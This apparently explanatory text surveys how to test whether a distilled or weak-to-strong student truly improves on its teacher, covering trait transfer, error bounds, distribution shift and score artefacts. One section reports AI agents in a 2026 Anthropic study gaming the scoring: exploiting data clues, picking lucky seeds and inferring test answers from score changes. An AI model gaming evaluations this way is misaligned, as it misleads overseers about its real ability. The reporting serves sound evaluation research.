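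Inspecting the training data is not enough to show what the student has copied. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often the biased teacher used each number, and 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in the Pythia models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits still transferred through faithful paraphrases, and even through text that contradicted them.

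Students can also copy harmful traits. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied a case in which 29.55% of a student's responses were malicious after such training. They found the direction inside the model that corresponded to the trait and limited how far training could move the student along it. This cut the malicious share to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task. However, developers can find this direction only if they already know which trait to look for.

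## Testing the student where the teacher gave no labels

A student can't copy the teacher's answers on examples the teacher didn't label. In the film-review experiment by Lang and colleagues, the two-word teacher skips every review that contains neither "incredible" nor "horrible". A student that had learned only the two-word rule would have to guess on those reviews and would get about half of them right. If it does much better, it must have learned something more about film reviews. Skipped examples are therefore a strong test, but a student can also carry the teacher's habits over to them.

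### Why labels can help on skipped examples

Lang and colleagues used the idea of expansion from their earlier theorem to prove a limit on the student's error on skipped examples. As before, among the reviews that truly belong to one class, α is the teacher's error on those it labeled, and m is the share of those labeled reviews on which student and teacher disagree. The student's error on the skipped reviews in that class is e. Suppose for now that the student gives each skipped review the same label as its neighbours, such as paraphrases that contain one of the keywords.

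1. The student is wrong on a share e of the skipped reviews. By expansion, the neighbours of these reviews make up at least c × e of the correctly labeled ones. The student is wrong on those too, so it disagrees with the teacher there.
2. The student is right on the other 1 − e. The neighbours of these make up at least c × (1 − e) of the mislabeled reviews. The student is right on those, so it disagrees with the teacher there as well.
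3. Adding the two gives m ≥ c[(1 − α)e + α(1 − e)], which rearranges to e ≤ (m − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)).

The full theorem allows for exceptions. Let r be the share of skipped reviews that the student labels differently from some neighbour, and let q be the size below which a group of reviews doesn't have to expand. Then

error on skipped reviews ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) r + max(q, (m − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))),

provided that m + r is less than c(1 − q − α). If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, the student disagrees with it 14% of the time, c is 1, and there are no exceptions, the student's error on skipped reviews is at most 5%.

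For the film reviews, the researchers measured the two kinds of expansion separately and used a version of the theorem that allows them to differ. The student's error rates are again the worst from five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to correctly labeled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to mislabeled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on error, skipped reviews | 0.37 | 0.33 |
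| Student's error, skipped reviews | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Student's error, labeled reviews | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Both error rates on skipped reviews are far below the 0.5 that guessing would give. The student did better on the positive reviews the teacher skipped than on those it labeled. That may be because few of the skipped reviews contain "horrible", the word that misled the teacher.

### How a teacher's habits spread

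In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied how far a teacher's influence extends in on-policy distillation. One of their teachers specialized in mathematics and was worse at science than its student. Training the student with this teacher on mathematics problems alone lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the teacher was good at science, training on mathematics problems raised the student's science score about as much as training on science problems did.

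This happened mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. With an unrelated teacher, the gains stayed mostly within the subject of the training problems. The researchers concluded that on-policy distillation passes on a way of reasoning rather than answers to particular problems. As further evidence, students learned as much from problems the teacher had failed in all four attempts as from problems it had solved in all four.

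A student can also beat its teacher on unlabeled tasks without having improved at them. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes a strong model that keeps its pretrained knowledge of other tasks while a specialized teacher trains it on one. The student outperforms the teacher on those other tasks, but it would have done so before the teacher trained it.

### Which results point to improvement

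The test therefore needs the teacher's score and the student's scores before and after training, all on the same examples. If the teacher normally skips an example, the evaluator can force it to answer or count it as guessing. The scores in this table are invented.

| Student before | Teacher | Student after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 70 | Improvement, and the student beats its teacher |
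| 60 | 50 | 60 | Neither, because the student only kept what it knew |
| 60 | 50 | 54 | Probably copying, because the student moved towards a weaker teacher |
| 60 | 80 | 72 | Neither, because the student learned but is still behind |
| 25 | 25 | 26 | Neither, because everyone is close to guessing on four-option questions |

In the third row, training might simply have damaged the student. Copying is the better explanation if the student's new errors match the teacher's and a control student with a different teacher doesn't make them.

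Yu and colleagues ran this kind of test on the student they had trained with a small mathematics expert. On GPQA-Diamond, the student rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, above the expert's 51.8%, which matches the first row. Plain distillation reached 54.4%. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the untrained student scored 26.3% and the expert 26.0%. Plain distillation left the student at 25.9%, which the researchers took as a sign that it had absorbed the expert's limitations, but a drop of 0.4 points is too small to support that by itself.

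### Building the test

It is better to test the student on a whole type of task, held out before the teacher labels anything, than on a random tenth of the training questions. The random tenth is not enough because the teacher's habits work just as well on questions that resemble the training set. In the household simulation, for instance, the developer could leave out every task that involves examining an object under a lamp, train the student on the rest, and test it on the lamp tasks.

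Another option is to train on easy examples and test on hard ones. Choosing the questions that the teacher got wrong in a single run would favour the student, since some of those failures are bad luck. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, instead rated questions using the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset. Their method comes from educational testing and assumes that

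chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the chance falls to 27% if the question is one unit harder. Fitting the formula to all the answers at once produces an estimate of each model's ability and each question's difficulty. The researchers then divided each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others.

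Gains were largest on groups of questions similar in difficulty to the training questions and shrank as the gap grew, sometimes leaving the model worse than before training. A student's gain on easy questions is therefore weak evidence of a gain on hard ones, and vice versa. Human ideas of difficulty were a poor substitute for the ratings. For example, the number of reasoning steps correlated with rated difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems but at −0.08 on another.

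For a policy that acts over many steps, the evaluator can change the starting state or the surroundings. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and the LIBERO-Pro benchmark alters them in controlled ways. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports results for π0.5, a robot policy fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations. It succeeded about 96% of the time under two kinds of change, but only 20.8% of the time when objects swapped positions and 0.75% when the same scene came with a different task. One would expect these results from a policy that mostly repeats recorded movements.

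A reasoning model trained on the same tasks scored between 57% and 73% under each of the four changes. It averaged 62.1%, against 53.3% for π0.5. These averages alone don't show how differently the two policies fail, so the evaluator should report results for each kind of change separately.

Testing changes of different sizes also shows how far from the recordings a policy still works. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) moves objects by three different amounts, starting with a shift of 5 centimetres and a turn of about six degrees. The robot's starting position is worth varying too. On LIBERO-Plus, a similar benchmark, changing it lowered the reasoning model's score by 36.5 percentage points, more than any other change did.

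Testing in new environments can also reveal an improvement that doesn't show in the training environments. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) note that a distilled policy sometimes outperforms the original in environments that neither has seen. Based on their theory, they recommend distilling several students, combining them, and using as much data from the training environments as possible.

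In any of these tests, only the evaluator should have the correct labels. A developer who needs some labels can set aside part of the held-out examples for tuning.

### Unlabeled data as training material

Developers often train a student on extra unlabeled examples, either with the teacher's labels added or just to familiarize it with a new kind of input. This can improve the student, but those examples can no longer show how it handles something new. *Libra-VLA* (2026), which presents a robot policy, reports separate results for policies trained on LIBERO and tested directly on LIBERO-Plus, and for policies that first train on altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus. Only the first set of results shows how a policy handles unfamiliar changes.

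The same care applies when a teacher labels data unlike its own training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) used 70% of a set of images of a kind unfamiliar to the teacher to train the student on the teacher's labels, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test. The student had not seen the test images, but it had trained on others of the same kind. The results therefore show what happens when a student learns from a teacher labeling unfamiliar data, not how the student performs on data unlike what it was trained on.

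### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

Students often gained little in those experiments, and some did worse than their teachers. The teacher was AlexNet, as in the OpenAI image experiment, and the student was a much stronger pretrained network. After plain training on the teacher's labels, the student scored 66.8% on ordinary photographs, compared with the teacher's 54.9%. The researchers also corrupted the photographs in various ways, such as by adding noise, and the student scored below its teacher on 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

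Natural changes caused similar trouble:

| Images and what changed | Teacher | Student | Ceiling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples, new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, different years | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The student could have learned all three tasks, since the ceiling model scored far higher with correct labels. On text, students still beat their teachers after a shift, usually by a small margin.

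Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, trains the student on labels from several teachers and learns how much weight to give each teacher. It starts with examples on which all the teachers agree. With three teachers, RAVEN raised the student's average on the three image tasks from 46.8% to 51.5%. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, without any correct labels to identify which one that was. The student still recovered only about 16% of the gap to the ceiling model.

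A teacher may also rely on a clue that happens to go with the right answer. If most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, a teacher can learn to judge by the background. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, and the exceptions, such as cows in deserts, form the minority group. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) worked out how the size of this group affects the student.

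Let ℓ be the minority's share of the teacher's labeled data, u its share of the student's unlabeled data and t its share of the test. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of labels and represents backgrounds in a completely different way from the teacher. Leaving out a common factor, the errors are then

- teacher: p + M(t − ℓ)²
- student: 1 + M(u − ℓ)²

where M grows with how different the groups look, and p, which is at least 2, reflects how complicated the teacher's representation of the background is. Take p = 3, M = 50, ℓ = 0.4 and t = 0.5. If the student's data has the same minority share as the teacher's, the student's error is 1 and the teacher's is 3.5. If the student's data has a minority share of only 0.1, the student's error rises to 5.5, and more labels won't bring it below the teacher's.

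Experiments on four image datasets matched the theory. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, a more balanced set of unlabeled images helped the student. But when the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, balancing the unlabeled images reduced the student's gain over the teacher. A likely reason is that balancing gave the student more images that the teacher mislabels.

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no information about groups. After ordinary training, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the teacher less heavily. This beat ordinary training in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. On a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, it improved average accuracy by a relative 7% and accuracy on the worst group by 21%. A test should therefore report the worst group's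 accuracy as well as the average.

Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, found that students smaller than their teachers fall further behind them on unfamiliar data, partly because the students learn spurious clues from the training set. Their method paraphrases each training example, gives less weight to the teacher's output when the teacher's answer changes, and also trains on correct labels. Compared with standard distillation, it improved results on unfamiliar data by an average of 4.3 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 14.9 points on answering questions.

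Without the correct labels, this weighting could backfire, because the method would give full weight to any mistake the teacher repeats on every paraphrase.

### Deciding when to follow the teacher

Some methods try to identify the teacher's bad labels before the student learns from them. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to predict whether it can already answer a question correctly. For this training, they check the student's answers to science exam questions from a dataset called ARC against the correct answers. On the new task, if the student predicts a more than 80% chance that its answer is right, it trains on that answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

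The table gives PGR for a student with 14 billion parameters and a teacher with 1.8 billion. The middle column shows a control that trains on the same ARC questions but doesn't use them to choose between labels.

| Task | Plain training | ARC questions, no selection | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 45% | 64% | 71% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 21% | 30% | 45% |

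Selection helped on all three tasks, but on the first two the control achieved most of the gain. A comparison with plain training alone would have overstated the benefit of selection.

BoolQ was harder with GPT-2, a much weaker teacher that scored 64.9%. Plain training reached only 65.9%. The confidence loss and two variants of it scored below the teacher, between 61.0% and 62.8%, while selective training reached 68.6%. Training a student to be more confident in its own predictions can therefore reduce accuracy if its confidence is a poor guide to whether those predictions are correct.

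How well the student's scores predict which questions it can answer depends on the subject. After training on ARC, it gave a higher score to a question it could answer than to one it couldn't 89% of the time on SciQ, 79% on BoolQ and 48% on grade-school mathematics. Guessing would give 50%. The method would need labeled mathematics problems before anyone could rely on it for mathematics.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, evaluate the teacher instead of the student. A trust function is a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. Training the trust function requires correct labels, but they can come from a different dataset. For general knowledge and mathematics, the researchers trained it on one set of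 questions and applied it to other sets in the same format. For chess, they used labeled puzzles from the same collection.

They report recovery, which resembles PGR but starts from the untrained student instead of the teacher:

recovery = (student − untrained student) / (student trained on correct labels − untrained student).

| Subject | Recovery, random teacher labels | Recovery, trusted labels |
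|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 12–91% | 93–114% |
| Mathematics | 73–85% | 89–93% |
| Chess puzzles | 70–96% | 76–111% |

The measured gain can depend heavily on whether the starting point is the teacher's score, as in PGR, or the untrained student's score, as in recovery. In one general-knowledge experiment, the teacher scored 43.1%, the untrained student 73.8% and the student trained on correct labels 81.2%. Training on random teacher labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, a PGR of 83% but a recovery of 12%. The untrained student already had a PGR of 81%. Training on trusted labels raised the student's score to 80.9%, a recovery of 96%.

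A recovery above 100% can come from the choice of questions rather than from teacher labels that are better than correct ones, because the comparison student trained on a different set of questions of the same size. In chess, the largest student scored 44.1% with trusted labels and 39.9% with correct labels on other puzzles. When the researchers kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones, it scored 43.6%, so the choice of puzzles accounted for 3.7 of the 4.2 points. The remaining half point may reflect strong moves that the puzzle collection counts as wrong.

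Trust functions became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Before using one on a new task format, a developer should check a sample of its choices against correct labels. The teacher is most likely to be wrong on the examples the trust function rejects. An evaluator can label some of these correctly, keep those labels out of training, and test whether the student does better on these examples than it did before training.

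## Higher scores that do not show better ability

A student can outscore its teacher on new questions by more than chance would explain and still not be better in the way its developers claim. The test data may contain a clue to the answers, or the student may only have learned to put its answer where the scoring program checks for it. Several such problems came up in a 2026 study at Anthropic during attempts to raise a single score.

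### An automated search for better training methods

Wen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The teacher was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a pretrained Qwen model with 4 billion. The three tasks were judging chatbot replies, mathematics solutions and computer programs. Each task had one test from the same source as the training data and another from a different or harder source. The second mathematics test, for example, used AIME competition problems.

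On chatbot replies, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the methods the researchers had tuned by hand. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel. Each started from a different vague hint, such as reweighting the data, and they shared findings and code. The work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

One of the agents' successful methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each teacher label as evidence of uncertain quality:

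1. The untrained student compares the two replies several times, with the question worded differently and the replies in both orders. Its average preference is a first estimate of the right answer.
2. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example. It uses clues such as the teacher's confidence and how much the student's preference changes with the wording.
3. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, A still has a 61% chance. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, A's chance falls to 21%.
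4. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels. The method then uses the student's new predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and repeats the process once more.

This method needs no correct labels for training and doesn't look like a trick. But it gained only 0.5 points, within the range of chance, on Claude Sonnet 4, a production-scale model. Wen and colleagues think the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, perhaps because they had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B. One trial of one method can't show that the agents' ideas fail at that scale.

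When the researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and code, they changed only the settings. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human-tuned result for code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse, because it relied on the student's judgement before training, which was much poorer for code.

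### Clues in the data

Some of the agents' high scores involved no learning from the teacher. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent had the student approve any solution that gave that answer. The coding task used programs from many language models so that no single model's style would dominate. An agent grouped the programs by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were mostly correct. Agents also ran the programs to see whether they worked.

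Anthropic disqualified the entries that relied on counting answers or running programs. These are sensible ways to check work, but they provide no evidence that a strong model can learn from a weak one, because the teacher contributes nothing.

The harder tests did not expose the shortcuts because the same clues were present there. For example, the most common answer to an AIME problem is also likely to be right. Testing on data from another source exposes a shortcut only if that source lacks the clue, and developers often don't know which clues to look for. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such patterns in advance, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, but they predicted none of the shortcuts the agents found. They recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

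A developer can run two easier checks first. One is to score a simple rule that uses only the suspected clue. If the rule does well, the test can't distinguish learning from exploiting the clue. The other is to shuffle the teacher's labels and retrain the student. If the student does about as well as before, its improvement didn't come from the teacher.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) prohibited another shortcut, copying a stronger model's behaviour. Agents in the study looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery, and without copying, any gain had to come from the method. The best methods also worked on unfamiliar data and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

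### Lucky training runs

Unlimited scoring let the agents in the Anthropic study select lucky runs. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated this. Agents also worked out the answers to individual test questions from changes in their score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

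If a method has an average PGR of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between seeds, the best of 20 seeds will have a PGR of about 0.39 on average. Some of that lead may be real, since one training run can produce a better model than another. A new set of test questions would show whether the chosen model is better. Testing whether the method is better would require training with new seeds, because anyone who repeats the method will get 0.20 on average.

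Results can vary widely between seeds. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports three runs of the same distillation method, which changed a student's accuracy on competition mathematics by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 percentage points. The average was a loss of 8.9 points, but someone who saw only the best run might conclude that distillation was harmless.

### More reliable, or able to solve more

A student's score can also rise because it solves familiar problems more often, without becoming able to solve new ones. To tell the difference, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

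1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Distillation can raise a student's score by making it much more reliable at a problem it could already solve. For example, a student that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 48 attempts about 91% of the time. If distillation raises its success rate on a single attempt to 60%, a gain of 55 points, its chance of success within 48 attempts rises by only 9 points.

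*Solving Without Stopping* used on-policy distillation to train students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. The researchers trained each size with three versions of the method and tested every student on three sets of mathematics problems, which gave 27 comparisons. In all 27, the distilled student's success rate with one attempt per problem was lower than the same student's rate with 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. Averaged over the three tests, the one-attempt rate was between 50% and 87% of the earlier rate. At most an eighth of a student's gain came from problems it had never solved before distillation.

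It would be easy to read too much into the 27 comparisons. One attempt after training is up against dozens before, so a student can fall short even if it has learned to solve many new problems. The fairer comparison gives it the same number of attempts before and after:

| Student and test | One attempt | At least one success in n attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, with reasoning, AIME 2026 (n = 48) | 14.8% → 32.9% | 40.0% → 70.0% |
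| 1.7 billion, with reasoning, average of three tests | 35.8% → 39.2% | 66.4% → 62.8% |
| 0.6 billion, with reasoning, average of three tests | 23.8% → 29.4% | 59.1% → 52.1% |
| 0.6 billion, direct answers, grade-school problems (n = 32) | 8.7% → 68.9% | 74.5% → 94.5% |

In the first row, the largest student went from solving 12 of 30 problems (40.0%) at least once to solving 21. Its score on one attempt, 32.9%, was still below that earlier 40.0%, so this counts as one of the 27. The students in the second and third rows became more reliable but did not solve a wider range of problems, although the 1.7-billion-parameter student's decline could be due to chance. The smallest student's majority-vote score over many attempts also did not improve, at 40.0% before distillation and 39.8% afterwards. The change in the last row is mostly one of format, because this student often gave no answer before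 distillation.

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a student could solve only after distillation. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter student 256 attempts at each of the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, before and after training with each of two teachers. When only the distilled student solved a problem, they gave the original student 768 more attempts at it and checked the reasoning by hand. In every case, either the original student eventually found a valid solution or the distilled student's solution was invalid.

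This is good evidence that distillation added little to what the student could solve, but weaker evidence that the student lost any ability. The original student solved 73 problems and the distilled versions solved 65 and 63, but only the original got extra attempts. The teachers also could add little new, since developers had made both by applying reinforcement learning to the original student.

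Distillation can raise a student's success rate on one attempt while lowering its success rate over many. Suppose it raises the student's one-attempt success rate on one problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on a harder problem from 2% to 0.5%. The average across the two problems rises from 26% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the student almost always solves the first problem both before and after distillation, but its chance of solving the second falls from 87% to 39%, so the average falls from 93% to 70%.

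Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, observed this in real models. Success on one attempt rose in all eight teacher-student pairs they tested. With the largest number of attempts, success fell by 2.5 to 7.9 points in three of the four mathematics pairs, but rose in the fourth and in all four pairs tested on coding or factual questions. They also proved that such a reversal can occur even when the teacher is better than the student on every problem, because training on one problem can change the student's answers to another.

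Greater reliability is still worth having, since most users ask a question once. The mistake is to report it as a new ability.

### When distillation does teach something new

The coding results of Ge and colleagues are harder to dismiss. A student taught by a coding specialist solved 70.1% of problems within the full number of attempts, up from 52.3%. A program is very unlikely to pass its tests by luck, so this student probably did learn to solve new problems.

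Earlier work by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning succeeded more often on one attempt, but that their base models solved more problems when both were given many attempts. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

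That student cloned its teacher's solutions. Unlike on-policy distillation, cloning can show the student steps that it would never have written. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared a publicly released student of the same kind with one trained only on questions that the starting model could already answer. It concluded that distillation expands the range of problems a student can solve when the teacher provides new knowledge, and that new patterns of reasoning alone are not enough.

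*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about on-policy distillation. Tang and Yang built an artificial task to separate facts from skills. The facts were entries in random tables, each giving an output digit for a pair of input digits, so a model could learn them only by memorizing. The skill was combining several lookups in the right order. They first taught students to do this in a chain, where each step uses the previous result. The teachers could also handle branching problems, where a model must solve two parts separately and then combine them.

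After distillation, the students solved 79.1% of branching problems on the first try, even when neither they nor the teacher had seen that arrangement of branches in training. Control students, whose teacher was a copy of the starting student, solved 0.7%. If the control students had that same chance on every problem, they would solve about 21% within 32 attempts, whereas the other students solved 88.1%. So the other students had gained a skill, not just become more reliable.

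New facts transferred poorly. Students recalled only 13.1% of the entries in the teacher's extra tables on the first try and 15.7% within 32 attempts. The usual on-policy loss weights each possible token by the student's own probability, so a correct answer that the student almost never gives has little influence on the loss. When Tang and Yang instead weighted tokens by the teacher's probability, as cloning does, recall rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another.

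This may explain why *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* found that knowledge mattered most, since it studied students that learned from the teacher's text. A student is most likely to gain a new ability when the teacher has something the student lacks and the training method can pass it on. Many mathematics experiments don't meet the first condition, because the student has already seen so much mathematics in pretraining.

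Testing a model with many attempts per question is unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, because random guessing among four options finds the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time. Wrong reasoning can also lead to a correct number. Yue and colleagues checked the hardest AIME problems that their untrained model had solved and, leaving out one unclear case, found valid reasoning for five out of six.

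### Format, length and stopping

A scoring program can only give credit for an answer it can find. On a single test,

score = share of attempts with an answer × accuracy of those attempts.

In *Solving Without Stopping*, the smallest student initially gave a recognizable answer in 19% of attempts without extended reasoning. Distillation raised this to 83%, and the student's average score rose from 4.8% to 32.8%. Its answers also became more accurate, but part of the gain came from giving recognizable answers more often, so the score alone would greatly exaggerate how much mathematics it had learned. Comparing accuracy only on problems the student answered both before and after training removes much of this exaggeration.

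Format problems can hide an improvement too. With extended reasoning, a student of the same size became 11.5 points more accurate on problems it answered both before and after distillation. But its answer rate fell by 25 points because many attempts reached the length limit before giving an answer. As a result, its score rose by only 5.6 points. Many of the unfinished attempts contained the correct value in the working.

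The scoring rule can also be too generous. The main score in this study counted an attempt as correct if any of its marked answers was right. One distilled student marked an average of 185 answers per attempt and scored 39.4%. It scored 25.6% without the credit for listing several different answers. Accepting only the last answer avoids this problem.

Cui and colleagues found an even clearer case of a misleading gain. A 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its answers reached the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers reached the limit, so the student was learning to produce text that the teacher scored highly rather than copying how the teacher writes. This teacher gave high scores to long, repetitive answers that it would rarely write itself. Leaving the cut-off answers out of training improved average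 accuracy by another 3.1 points. A developer should therefore report how many answers finish without being cut off, along with the score.

Reinforcement learning (RL) raises the same issue. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) is about how much of RL's apparent gain on unfamiliar tasks comes from answer format.

### Style without substance

When people or other models judge the answers, a student can score well by imitating its teacher's style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) trained open models on conversations with ChatGPT, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The students had picked up ChatGPT's style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the model used a list 13% of the time before this training and 81% after it, nearly as often as ChatGPT did when it answered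 a second time.

The students' knowledge had not improved. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after training on these conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31%. GPT-4 also rated the students highly, so using it in place of the human raters would not have exposed the problem. The students did improve when the training data matched the test. Training on 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers raised the same model's score to 27%. The models in this study are now very old, but raters can still mistake a confident style for accuracy.

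Newer students can imitate the appearance of careful reasoning in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) examined 40 wrong answers from a student of DeepSeek-R1 on questions about medical codes. In most of them, the student used the language of self-correction without correcting its mistake. In Tang and Yang's artificial task, students that had failed to learn the new facts still wrote out every step in the right format but got digits wrong in most of the lookups.

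But a teacher's way of reasoning can also help a student even when the teacher's answers are wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on a stronger model's reasoning could improve a student even when that reasoning led to a wrong answer, sometimes more than training on correct solutions written by people. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) likewise found that training on solutions with wrong final answers remained competitive with training on correct ones. The students in these studies did improve, since they got more questions right, but they can't have done so by learning correct answers from the teacher. Training a second student on the teacher's failed solutions is therefore a useful control for finding out what the first student learned.

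A developer can separate style from substance by checking facts directly, using expert raters, or having another model rewrite both answers in the same style before anyone rates them.

### Questions the student has seen before

A student may beat its teacher because its pretraining data contained the test questions or close copies of them. Burns and colleagues thought this might have made their weak-to-strong results too optimistic. Their large models had very probably read science questions like those in one of their tests, and a skill that a model has seen people demonstrate may be easier to draw out than one it has never seen. Their image experiment was partly a check on this, because its students beat the AlexNet teacher despite being pretrained without category labels.

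The usual way to check for memorized answers is to test the student on new questions, and the teacher should answer them too. Suppose a student scores 80 on public questions from several years ago and 62 on new ones, while its teacher scores 70 and 66. The teacher's 4-point drop suggests that the new questions are only slightly harder, so the student's 18-point drop suggests that it remembered some of the old ones. The student also scores lower than its teacher on the new questions.

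The questions must be newer than both models' training data. Tang and Yang collected 809 factual questions about things that entered public discussion in 2026, after their student's training data ended. The student still answered 11.3% of them correctly before distillation, so a score above zero doesn't prove that a model has seen the answers. Their "MATH-2026" test is less safe than its name suggests, because some of its problems come from a collection published in 2024, before the student model's release.

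Distillation data can also overlap with the test. Before training, *Solving Without Stopping* removed 1,139 problems that also appeared in well-known mathematics tests. Paraphrased questions are harder to find than exact copies.

### A teacher at a disadvantage

A student can seem to outperform its teacher if the teacher is tested in a weaker mode. The 8-billion-parameter teacher in *Solving Without Stopping* averaged 59.5% when it answered directly and 85.7% when it reasoned at length first. The largest student averaged 65.1% with extended reasoning. That is almost six points above the teacher's direct answers, but more than 20 points below the teacher's score with extended reasoning. The study itself compared each student with the teacher in the same mode.

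Prompts can have the same effect. A student trained on thousands of examples in a test's format will have learned to follow it, while its teacher may not have encountered the format before. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in a 2025 essay that incorrect evaluations of the starting models cast doubt on recent claims about reinforcement learning for language models. The developer should choose the teacher's prompt, reasoning mode and length limit on a separate set of questions, and compare the teacher's score with those others have published for the same model.

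### Signs and controls

| Artefact | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Clue in the data | A simple rule that ignores the teacher scores well | Score the rule alone, shuffle the teacher's labels, and test on a separately built dataset |
| Lucky seed | The best run is far above the average | Repeat with new seeds and report every run |
| Repeated use of the test | The score rises with each submission but falls on new questions | Keep a final test that nobody uses during development |
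| Reliability mistaken for new ability | Success rises on one attempt but not on many | Give the student equally many attempts before and after training |
| Lucky guesses | Correct answers follow invalid reasoning | Check the reasoning, or use tasks that are hard to guess |
| Answer format | More attempts contain a recognizable answer | Compare accuracy on problems answered both before and after training |
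| Length and stopping | Answers hit the length limit or repeat themselves | Report how many answers finish, and test several limits |
| Many answers per attempt | The score falls when only the last answer counts | Accept one final answer |
| Style | Raters prefer the student, but its factual accuracy doesn't improve | Check facts and rewrite both answers in one style |
| Questions seen in pretraining | The student's score drops more than the teacher's on new questions | Use questions newer than both models' training data |
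| Teacher at a disadvantage | The teacher improves with another prompt or mode | Tune the teacher's settings on separate questions |

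## Judging improvement without correct answers

Almost every check described so far needs correct answers for at least some test cases. When the student is meant to surpass the people who supervise it, nobody may be able to provide those answers. The supervisors can still run both models on any number of new cases and count the disagreements. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree. If they disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 20 percentage points above the teacher's to 20 points below it, and the unlabeled results would look the same.

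### Two worlds with the same outputs

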